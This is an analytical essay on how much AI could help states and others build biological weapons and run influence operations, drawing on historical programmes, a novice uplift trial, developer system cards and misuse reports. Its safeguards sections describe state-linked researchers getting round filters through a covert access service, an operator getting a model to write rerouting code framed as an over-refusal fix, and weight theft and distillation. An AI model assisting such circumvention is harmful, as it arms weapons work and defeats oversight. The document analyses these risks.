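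Freedom from political control did not guarantee success either. South Africa's political and military leaders left their programme's director alone, and he exploited his freedom for personal gain. The American programme had access to scientists from leading universities, but it had low priority, lacked unified management and was repeatedly reorganised. Nobody was responsible for defending it to the government and keeping its funding steady, so projects stopped and started.

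According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, these problems explain why the Soviet programme had achieved only about as much as the American one by the 1960s, despite a head start that she puts at 20 years. She says they also explain why it failed to produce weapons based on genetically engineered agents in its last two decades, despite receiving enormous resources. Leitenberg likewise found that the Soviet stockpile in 1990 still consisted of unmodified strains.

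Vogel found similar difficulties in civilian science. She studied an experiment at a New York laboratory that had alarmed security analysts because the researchers had used published information and supplies that anyone could buy. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, Vogel found that the experiment depended on one manual task that some members of the laboratory did much better than others. A visiting researcher from Belgium took a year to learn the task, then could not repeat it when he went home. His colleagues suspected that some difference in local conditions was the cause.

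Vogel's *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* applies this kind of analysis to the fear that Soviet weapons scientists would take their knowledge to other countries after 1991. If the knowledge belongs to a team, one emigrant can take only part of it. Western governments paid many former weapons scientists to stay where they were and do civilian research. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley at first supported this policy for all institutes, but came to think that in some of them it preserved the teams that could restart a weapons programme.

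The interviews are imperfect evidence because participants were recalling secret work from decades earlier, and people who spent their careers mastering a craft may overrate its difficulty. However, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that several veterans first told her a terrorist could easily make a biological weapon, and changed their minds only when she asked them to go through the stages one by one. Their second answer was more considered, but her questions also encouraged it.

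Written information also helped the Soviet Union more than a strict emphasis on tacit knowledge would suggest. Leitenberg reports that after 1945 Soviet scientists learned from the wartime Japanese and American programmes, particularly from two books by an American researcher. The Pentagon later published technical details of its own weapons, and Soviet specialists apparently copied them. Nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 had a visible forerunner in the American programme. An experienced team could learn from documents which ideas were worth pursuing, although the failed transfer between institutes shows that documents could not replace practice.

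### The Soviet programme built weapons anyway

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who reviewed the book for the roundtable, asks how the Soviet Union accomplished anything if its programme was so badly organised. He accepts that biological weapons are hard to make, but objects that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley never clearly defines success, so readers can't tell how far they can rely on the barriers. He suggests that the Soviet programme's size and fragmentation may even have helped by letting scientists avoid some of Moscow's interference, whereas Iraq's smaller staff could not escape Saddam Hussein's.

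Hymans also argues that a weapon for causing mass death may be easier to make than one for use in battle. Generals want a weapon that hits a chosen target, has prompt and predictable effects and spares their own troops. A government that wanted only to kill large numbers of civilians would not need most of these features. He cites an accidental release from a Soviet facility in 1979, which in his view might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown towards the city.

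In her reply, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites a footnote in the book that defines an effective weapon as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered. She agrees that, by this definition, the Soviet Union and the United States succeeded, even though their armed forces were dissatisfied, and that Iraq, South Africa and Aum did not. She attributes the Soviet achievements to earlier research and to a few institute directors and politicians who overcame the system's faults. Their improvements did not spread to other institutes because the programme was so fragmented. She rejects autonomy as the explanation for the difference between the Soviet and Iraqi results, since Soviet scientists had little of it and South Africa's unsuccessful programme had plenty.

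Her definition of success matters a good deal for the argument about AI and catastrophe. Judged by what the Soviet military wanted, the programme was a costly disappointment. Leitenberg notes that its delivery systems could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, and that nobody has found evidence of a biological warhead on an intercontinental missile. But a weapon can cause a catastrophe without meeting a military's requirements, and one badly managed state got through every practical stage of making weapons capable of mass casualties.

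A programme's goal also affects whether we should count it as a failure. Hymans points out that South Africa's programme did what its sponsors mainly wanted, which was to supply poisons for assassinations. Cross and Carus add that most programmes since the Second World War belonged to intelligence and security services and focused on assassination. Such a programme can end without an effective weapon of war because nobody tried to build one. The long list of small state programmes is therefore weaker evidence of insurmountable obstacles than it seems.

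But Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer, thinks the Soviet programme as a whole worked so badly that its failure with genetic engineering is not a good test of whether the technique could produce new weapons. Lynn Eden, who introduced the discussion, asks whether the argument will hold for newer methods of gene editing, which arrived as the book was being finished. Evidence from the historical programmes cannot settle that, because all of them used older biology.

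### Why Aum Shinrikyo failed with biology

Aum had several advantages that the objection attributes to states. It was rich, owned land and buildings, and recruited science graduates. It was also a registered religion, which made the Japanese police slow to investigate it. Its biological attacks nevertheless caused no known casualties. Its chemical attack on the Tokyo underground in March 1995 killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

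The most detailed account of the difference is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The researchers interviewed important members of the cult, including some on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. They concluded that a group like Aum could master chemical weapons more easily than biological ones, and that the cult had trouble dispersing either kind.

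Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the study, attributed part of the difference to tacit knowledge. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports his view that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe. The cult's leading biologist, Seiichi Endo, had done graduate research on viruses, but the cult chose to work with bacteria. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says Endo's training was of no use for the agents Aum had selected. She also found that the group lost practical knowledge when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons.

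Danzig and colleagues also found faults in the cult's management. Its strict hierarchy made the weapons projects easy to start and fund, but distorted how members developed the weapons and judged their progress, since followers who regarded their leader as divine were unlikely to tell him that a weapon did not work.

Aum's chemical programme is the best evidence that better management alone would not have made its biological programme succeed. The chemical programme had the same leader, the same secrecy and the same reluctance to report bad news, yet it produced a weapon that killed people. The comparison is imperfect, because the chemists were better matched to their task, and biology might have gone better with a specialist in bacteria. But the shortage of suitable specialists is itself an obstacle for small groups, which have to choose from the few people willing to join them, while a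 government can hire from a whole country.

Some of the management problems are hard for any secret group to avoid, because such a group has to value loyalty, move when it fears discovery and limit who knows what. Iraq had similar problems even with a government's protection. A typical terrorist group would probably have done worse than Aum, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley regards as better placed than most because it had money and years of stability and operated more like a state than like a group constantly on the run.

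One case is not enough to tell how often such groups will fail. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade the Aum cult. Danzig and colleagues compare the danger from groups like Aum to Russian roulette, with most chambers empty but some loaded.

### The 2001 anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Bleek lists the letters and Aum's programme as the only two known cases in which non-state actors tried to make and spread biological weapons of this kind.

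The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had prepared and sent the letters alone. He had worked with anthrax for many years, and investigators used genetic tests to link the spores in the letters to a flask in his care. He killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010.

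A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the laboratory evidence at the FBI's request and reported in 2011. It found the genetic results consistent with the flask as the source, but thought they supported the connection less firmly than the Justice Department had claimed. It concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from, and it found no scientific basis for estimating how much time or skill the sender had needed. The committee did not assess whether Ivins was guilty, and the FBI replied that its conclusion rested on the whole investigation, including his behaviour and his unexplained late hours in the laboratory.

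If the FBI was right, the case falls between a lone actor and a state. Ivins would have acted alone and on his own initiative, but with skills, materials and equipment from his government job. Over his career he had acquired the tacit knowledge that Aum lacked. Because he needed no organisation, he would also have avoided most of the coordination and secrecy problems that hampered the Soviet and Iraqi programmes. This would support the view that ordinary lone actors are limited by hands-on skill and access, while showing that one insider can sometimes produce a working weapon even though a wealthy cult failed to.

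The committee's doubts limit what can be concluded from this case. If someone else sent the letters, that person may have been another insider or an outsider with less training, and the scientific evidence does not establish how much training was necessary. The attack was also small, and the letters do not meet Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's definition of a weapon that can cause mass casualties. Making a small amount of material does not solve the problems of large-scale production and delivery that stalled Iraq's programme.

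### What states overcame, and at what cost

States with money and staff got through the early stages fairly reliably. The Soviet Union and Iraq both obtained materials, built facilities and produced agents, though Iraq needed about six years of serious work to fill munitions. Aum also had money and buildings but never had a biological agent that harmed anyone, so the states' advantage was mostly in trained people and the time and protection they had to learn.

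States needed years to develop hands-on skill. Soviet virologists took about five years with experienced teachers, and the Americans took about twenty without them. Governments could absorb failures in a way that Aum could not. One Soviet institute spent two years on a weapon it could not reproduce, but it kept its staff and budget and was able to call in the designers. For a small group hiding from the police, two wasted years could well end the project.

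The ability to deliver agents separated the superpowers from everyone else. Iraq had agents but no good way to spread them. The Soviet Union had tested 13 agents with delivery systems by 1990, after six decades of work. If 65,000 people worked on the programme, that is 5,000 per agent. This is only a rough indication of the work involved, because many had other tasks and they did not all serve at the same time.

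Extra resources helped least with coordination and secrecy. The Soviet Union could build another institute more easily than it could get two institutes to share knowledge, and as it expanded, it had to keep more people apart to preserve secrecy. Its genetic engineering programme was the best funded on record but among the least successful at producing weapons.

Practical obstacles therefore do constrain states. A major power overcame them with decades of effort and tens of thousands of people, but a regional power with money and scientists did not fully overcome them in the time it had. Most other governments never committed enough to find out whether they could. For AI to change a state's prospects much, it would have to shorten the years of learning, improve delivery or help separated teams share knowledge, because a lack of materials, facilities or published information seldom held a determined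 state back.

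## What AI adds to a state biological programme and to a novice

The best evidence about novices is a randomised trial in a working laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. They had eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, working with a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Half could search the internet but not use language models. The other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

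Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory and supplies, but no instructions. They had to work out which materials to use, and they could try each task as often as they liked. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the group with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further through the procedures, and their completion rates were higher at 21 of the 22 recorded steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

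The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Participants with AI asked for materials sooner than those without it but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Heavy AI users did no better at growing cells than light users. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean.

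The result for growing cells also qualifies the historical evidence about tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be hard without a mentor, yet more than half the internet group managed it. Novices can evidently learn some laboratory skills from videos and practice within weeks, though very few participants could combine several of them.

### What the trial leaves open

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect from the models of mid-2025, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

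Unlike a real attacker, the participants did not have to buy equipment, set up a laboratory or avoid attention. They also had only 39 four-hour sessions, or about four weeks of full-time work, while a determined person could keep going for much longer.

The models have improved a great deal since then, and there appears to be no comparable public trial with 2026 models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced AI. Righetti, one of the trial's co-authors, had assumed in his own risk model that a future AI system would make people with bachelor's degrees eleven times as likely to succeed at making a virus. The trial found nothing close to that effect, but it did not test a system as capable as the one he assumed.

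Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist who made an explosive through complicated chemical syntheses. The case shows that a motivated person can learn difficult technical work alone. It is weaker evidence about biology, since the Aum cult also succeeded with chemistry but failed with living organisms.

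The trial excluded anyone with real laboratory experience, so its results don't directly show how much AI would help the staff of a state programme. The researchers suspect that experts might gain more than novices, because experts can recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next.

### Known weapons and novel ones

AI developers assess help with known weapons separately from help with new ones. Anthropic calls its two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, and OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework uses the levels High and Critical.

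| | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: the model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain a weapon that could cause a catastrophe, and to use it | CB-2: the model can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon |
| OpenAI | High: the model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat |

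A model also reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can complete the whole process of making a known or novel biological threat without human intervention.

The first column mostly describes novices and the second mostly experts, but states may be interested in both kinds of weapon. A government starting a programme today might begin with known agents, since even the Soviet stockpile consisted of unmodified strains.

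CB-2 is also an awkward measure of the risk from states. It depends on whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist. A state that employs such specialists doesn't need to replace them, but a model could still speed up their work, which would add to the risk without counting towards the threshold.

Anthropic changed the definition of CB-2 in 2026. The older version covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the earlier text referred to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and that Anthropic considers the new wording a clarification. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's models may now give significant help to relevant threat actors without meeting the new definition, so a model that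 has not reached CB-2 could still be useful to a state.

### What developers found in 2026

In its *System Card* for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (June 2026), Anthropic treats the underlying model as having CB-1 capabilities and judges that it falls short of CB-2, but says this judgement is much less clear than for earlier models. It also thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and expects the model to speed up expert teams developing a novel weapon and materially improve their chances of success.

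The closest evidence to CB-2 came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three teams had a plant disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist. Two of the three generalist teams produced better plans than any specialist team. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

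If 16 hours is two working days, the teams worked about 36 times faster than the graders' estimate. No team did the exercise without AI, so the comparison depends on that estimate. The teams also produced only written plans. If such planning took a tenth of a weapons programme's time, doing it 36 times faster would shorten the programme by less than 10%.

In another exercise, five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of AI, developed scenarios for a biological catastrophe. The teams reported moderate to high uplift from AI at most stages, with the least in acquisition and production. Close examination found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic says it could not test the biological designs in a laboratory, so it does not know whether they would work.

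Anthropic gave two main reasons for judging that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2. The model was good at combining and extending published work but rarely produced anything reviewers considered new. It also showed poor judgement, sometimes identifying a flaw in a plan but proceeding anyway, and underestimating how small errors add up over a long project. These weaknesses are serious in biological work, where laboratory failures compound.

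Later system cards have not changed the overall judgement. According to a review by MCNAIR, Anthropic again concluded before releasing Mythos 5.1 in September that the model could not replace the specialised expertise that CB-2 describes. The reviewers point out that the decision depended on labour-intensive evaluations, which tend to be small, so one or two unusually strong teams can change the result.

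Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports that this model also has CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in the biological and chemical evaluations and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

Mythos 5.2 followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the system card on another 16-hour exercise, this time about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days without AI, compared with 8.4 for reports that teams had written with Opus 5.5. A team of specialists wrote the best report, but no report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model still overestimated how novel its ideas were. Thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the model has not reached CB-2, but wants the company to explain what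 result would have changed its decision.

All these findings come from a company testing its own products, although it used outside experts and graders. The company has a commercial reason to avoid crossing a threshold that would restrict sales, but also some incentive to present its models as powerful. The June card's warning about well-resourced actors is more credible because it made the release harder to justify.

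### Why uplift might grow with skill

An expert is better able than a novice to catch a model's mistakes. The reviewers of Mythos 5 found invented citations and data, arithmetic errors and occasional biological mistakes that would have ruined a project if unnoticed. The model presented invented figures as confidently as those it had found. A trained biologist can discard a bad suggestion in minutes, while a novice may spend weeks on it.

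Experts also ask better questions. In the chemical tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model performed at the user's own level of expertise. The company adds that the model's scientific performance fell quickly when users guided it badly. This matches Hong and colleagues' explanation for their novices' results.

A state's scientists can also test what a model proposes. If one of ten suggested approaches works, a staffed laboratory can find it, but a person without a laboratory cannot test them. Soviet specialists used published American research in much the same way.

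Biological design tools make this advantage larger. These AI models learn from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, rather than ordinary text. Some predict what a given sequence will do, and others propose new sequences with a desired property. In September 2025, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, reported that they had used such a model to design complete viruses that infect bacteria. They had to make and test about 300 designs to find the 16 that worked. They had excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from the model's training data.

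General language models are starting to do some of the specialist work that design tools used to require. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on a problem that the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had given to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. The task was to use laboratory measurements of some sequences to predict how others would behave and to propose better ones. Mythos 5's average prediction score was above the 90th percentile of the human scores, and one of its eight attempts produced a better design than any of the people had. Anthropic treats this as an early sign of the ability to design new biological sequences, but not as sufficient evidence of it.

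The Dyno test could support either side of the argument. A well-equipped programme can use the model to run many more design projects. But the model also gives people with much less training a skill that used to be rare, at least for the part of the work done on a computer.

### Why experts might gain less

The opposing argument is that an expert already knows most of what a model can tell a novice. A virologist at a state institute has read the literature and can ask colleagues about what it does not cover. If a model mainly recombines published knowledge, as the reviewers of Mythos 5 found, it saves the virologist time but does not enable work that was previously impossible. Chan and colleagues expected a smaller relative uplift for states for the same reason.

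The crop exercise gives this argument some support. With AI, the general microbiologists did at least as well as the specialists, so the model may have helped the less expert teams more. The exercise cannot establish this, because it had only six teams and none worked without AI. Everyone doing the biology had a doctorate, so the result also does not suggest that AI would bring a novice to the same level.

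These two arguments are compatible if uplift rises with skill at first and then falls. A complete novice cannot make good use of AI's answers, and a world-leading specialist may need few of them. People in between, with sound training and a laboratory but no experience of the specific problem, could gain the most. AI would then add less to an established weapons programme than to a government that has competent biologists and is starting a new one. Iraq in 1985 was closer to that second case than the Soviet Union was.

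The evidence for this pattern is thin. Hong and colleagues studied only novices, and Anthropic's exercises mostly involved people with doctorates. Nobody has published a trial that gave both groups the same laboratory task, with and without AI. That would be the most direct way to settle the question, but the trial would have to use harmless work, and its results might not carry over to weapons.

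Even a large gain for experts would not necessarily remove the obstacles that held back past programmes. A model could help isolated teams share knowledge, but only if a government gave one system access to the work of several secret laboratories, which would weaken the separation that secrecy depends on. None of the 2026 exercises tested whether AI reduces the years a team needs to become skilled.

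### Who gets past the safeguards

The public version of Anthropic's newest model blocks most biology research, and organisations have to apply for access to the less restricted version (see Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026)). A novice with bad intentions is unlikely to be approved, but a scientist working for a state programme at a real institute looks like a legitimate customer.

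A government can also try to steal the model. According to Anthropic's June system card, a highly capable state that made a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing its trained parameters. Anthropic does not believe such states are prioritising this.

Another route is to train a new model on the answers of an existing one, which is called distillation. Anthropic says it has caught several Chinese developers doing this with Claude on a large scale. Its research found that distillation can pass on dangerous capabilities, including biological ones, even when the copied answers contain little about biology. The safeguards do not pass to the new model. If the developer then publishes that model, novices can download it too, and the state loses this advantage.

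### Scientists linked to states

Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could contribute to biological weapons. Anthropic withholds the names of the countries and institutions. According to Anthropic, no other private company had published evidence of this kind.

| Who used Claude | Subject of the research | Help from Claude |
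|---|---|---|
| Virologists who used a covert access service, some with military ties | Making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity | None with the first grant application, which a filter blocked; later, editing |
| A researcher at a credible institution | How bird flu adapts to mammals | Planning, data analysis and editing, on weaker models |
| A reseller's customer writing for a state-associated laboratory | How relatives of smallpox disable the immune system | A complete grant application in about an hour |
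| A researcher in a state-supported programme | Venom toxins as possible medicines | A catalogue of toxins and a system for designing new ones |
| A researcher in a national programme | Redesigned toxins | Design work and deliberately vague progress reports |

None of the five cases involves a lone amateur or a confirmed weapons programme. The people involved are working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant any harm. All the projects could serve medicine or public health. For example, the third project aimed to weaken a virus by removing one of its genes, which is why the filter let it through. However, the same knowledge can help someone preserve that gene's function or transfer it to another virus.

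The cases support the view that state-linked scientists can get access to American models. In the first, Anthropic found that the access service had dozens of life scientists as customers. It banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. The operator then rerouted sensitive biology questions to other companies' models, which were more willing to answer. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator had described the change as a fix for excessive refusals.

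Safeguards still made some difference. In the bird flu case, they blocked the researcher's work on stronger models, so the researcher did all of it on two of Anthropic's weakest. They exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks, but Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical. This group probably also had the virus itself, which no chatbot can provide.

The clearest time saving in the five cases was on the grant application, which took an hour with Claude supplying the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. But a grant application comes at the start of a project, and the experiments take as long as before.

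Like the report's cyber cases, these five can't show how common such work is. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity that it connected with institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic thinks the evidence suggests that state-linked researchers routinely get round its restrictions to do research with possible military uses, but not that an AI-assisted biological attack is imminent.

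### Current state programmes

The most detailed public assessments of suspected state programmes come from the United States. In its April 2024 arms-control compliance report, the State Department assessed that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes, in violation of the treaty that bans them. It was less definite about Iran and China. It judged that Iran had not given up its intention to research biological agents and toxins for offensive purposes. It expressed concern about research at Chinese military medical institutions and said it could not tell whether China had eliminated its historical programme. All four governments deny having biological weapons programmes.

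The public versions of these assessments leave out most of the intelligence, so outsiders cannot check them, and the same government was badly wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003. But if it is right about even one country, that country already has the staff, facilities and intention that AI cannot supply, so even a small uplift could matter.

No public evidence shows a government using AI to develop a biological weapon. The closest example is Anthropic's fourth case, which involved a researcher on a state-supported project. Anthropic writes that international compliance assessments have raised concerns about the country where the researcher worked, including concerns about the same class of toxins and the use of AI to develop weapons from them. Other governments were therefore already worried about this area of work, but that does not show that the project was part of a weapons programme.

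The absence of evidence is only mildly reassuring. The Soviet programme operated for 18 years after its expansion in 1971 before a senior scientist defected and described it to the British. Many of its researchers did not know the real purpose of their work. Scientists in a similar programme today could use AI for months and honestly describe every request as medical research.

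## State influence operations

An influence operation needs no laboratory or dangerous materials, and much of the work is writing, translating and posting, which language models do well. The practical obstacles should therefore be as low here as anywhere. But the operators also have to get strangers to notice and believe them, and AI has so far helped much less with that.

### The steps, and what a state adds

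| Step | Where a state has an advantage | Where it meets the same limits as anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an audience | Intercepted messages, informants, official records | A profile of someone does not reveal what would change their mind |
| Making content | Salaried writers, linguists and forgers | Few limits remain, since AI can do much of this work |
| Running accounts and outlets | Broadcasters, front organisations, years of funding | Platforms and journalists can expose and remove them |
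| Reaching people | Radio, television, friendly newspapers, embassies | People have little attention to spare |
| Changing beliefs or behaviour | Years of repetition, and sometimes threats | Existing loyalties, and distrust of foreign governments |

Russia's Internet Research Agency, which tried to influence the 2016 US election, had to hire people for most of these steps. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, the agency's team of 400 published almost 1,000 items a week at its height and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users. That estimate counts people whose feeds may have carried the material, whether or not they read it.

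In 2023 the political scientist Gregory Eady and colleagues compared Americans' Twitter feeds from the 2016 presidential election with their answers to repeated surveys. They found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency, and that exposure had no meaningful relationship with changes in attitudes or voting. The agency had plenty of staff and content, but its posts mostly reached a small group of heavy Twitter users.

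### A Russian-linked site before and after AI

The best measurement of what AI adds to production comes from DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied articles word for word, largely from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT, and changed little more than the name of the source. After that date, its operators had a language model rewrite articles, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. They sometimes forgot to delete the model's notes, one of which named OpenAI's GPT-3.

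The site published about 2.4 times as many articles a day after it began using AI. Wack and colleagues compared the AI period with the site's busier months, leaving out the two months before the change because output had dropped then and including them would have exaggerated the increase. The articles also covered a wider range of topics. The operators could take an ordinary news story, or a Russian one, and have the model translate it and add a partisan slant. They also had the model score stories for importance, presumably to help them choose which to use.

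To test whether quality had suffered, the researchers showed articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period, to 880 American adults. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the main claim. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

These results compare AI with copying, not with a staff of writers. The site averaged about 94 articles a day over the eight months, most of them before the switch, so publishing in large volumes was already easy. Wack and colleagues also acknowledge that something else in the operation may have changed at the same time as the technology.

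The study did not measure the site's audience. The site's best-known success was a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it online, including members of the US Congress. It was one of more than a dozen stories the operators had carefully invented. The thousands of rewritten articles probably served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper.

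### Choosing an audience

In August 2025 Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University described internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with links to the government. According to the documents, the company had compiled profiles of at least 117 members of Congress. The documents also describe work aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan, and a system for creating realistic fake personas that adapt to their audience. GoLaxy told The New York Times that its products relied mainly on public data, and denied running a network of fake accounts or building psychological profiles.

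If the documents are genuine, they are good evidence that GoLaxy, a contractor, collected data on American politicians and wanted to sell targeted persuasion. They do not prove that it ran a campaign in the United States, and the Vanderbilt researchers did not find one. They also do not show that the profiles made anyone easier to persuade, and a company seeking government contracts has a reason to exaggerate what its product can do.

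Organisations without a state's resources can now build similar profiles. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes a Turkish technology company that used census and electoral data to target voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies. In another case, people linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition movement, collected material from more than 500 social media channels. They sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history.

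States keep an advantage over lone attackers where they can act on what they learn. Anthropic found an operator, possibly a contractor for Chinese state security, who was trying to recruit informants among people close to Uyghur fighters in Syria. The operator picked out people with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom only the Chinese authorities can threaten.

### How investigators grade reach

AI companies usually grade campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo devised in 2020, before he joined OpenAI. It has six categories:

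- **One:** the content stays in one community on one platform.
- **Two:** it appears on several platforms or spreads to several communities, but not both.
- **Three:** it appears on several platforms and spreads to several communities.
- **Four:** it gets into established media.
- **Five:** politicians or celebrities amplify it or respond to it.
- **Six:** it leads to a policy change or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

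Anthropic and OpenAI published these grades in 2026:

| Campaign | Who ran it | Main route to an audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ukrainian campaign in Latin America | Russian operators | A false think tank, schools, news media | 5 |
| Pro-Russian news in the Central African Republic | A Russian state-aligned network | FM radio, Telegram, local news | 4 |
| Articles about the US-Iran war | Operators in Iran, apparently a hired firm | About a dozen real news sites | 4 |
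| Iranian "cognitive warfare" | State propaganda institutions | Iranian messaging channels | 3 |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | An operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake influencer accounts | 3 |
| International Burke Institute | Operators in Russia | Telegram and other social media | 3 (lower end) |
| False news for rural Bangladesh | One person | Facebook, YouTube, TikTok | 3 |
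| About 70 false news sites | A French advertising agency | Its own sites and X accounts | 2 |
| Malaysian election platform | A Turkish technology company | About 1,000 X accounts, a false news site | 2 |
| Iranian exile campaign | People linked to the People's Mojahedin | The movement's own media | 2 |
| Posts about technology and tariffs | Accounts probably run from China | X | 1 |
| Pro-government posts in Kenya | One person | One social media platform | 1 |

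The campaigns in the top three rows all got their material into existing media or institutions. Anthropic likewise found that most of the content in its cases drew little or no genuine engagement, and that state broadcasters provided the widest reach. The Russian mercenary company Wagner set up the radio station in the Central African Republic in 2017. Claude helped to write its scripts, its staff contracts and the criteria for ranking its journalists, but the Category Four rating mainly reflects the station's existing audience.

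State backing does not guarantee an audience. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports no sign that the tariff posts had spread beyond a single platform. The Russian promoters of the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel, did only a little better. Most of their posts got few views, although their Telegram channels reportedly had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*.

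The grades are a rough guide because the scale measures how content spreads, not how many people saw it or whether it changed their minds. The operator in Bangladesh got the same grade as Iran's propaganda institutions because matching videos appeared on three platforms, yet Anthropic found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. The companies also publish only the cases they notice and consider important, so the twelve grades can't be used to estimate how often state campaigns outperform others.

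### What the most successful campaign used AI for

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that the Latin American campaign was the first it had placed in Category Five. Russian operators impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded some schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. Polish media reported on one of the events, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament proposed banning professed Bandera supporters from entering the country (KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026)).

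The operators also ran a fake think tank, the Social Research Center, and hired people in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the center published was original research by these employees rather than AI-generated text. A lone actor could impersonate a school authority by email, but would struggle to pay and manage a research staff abroad.

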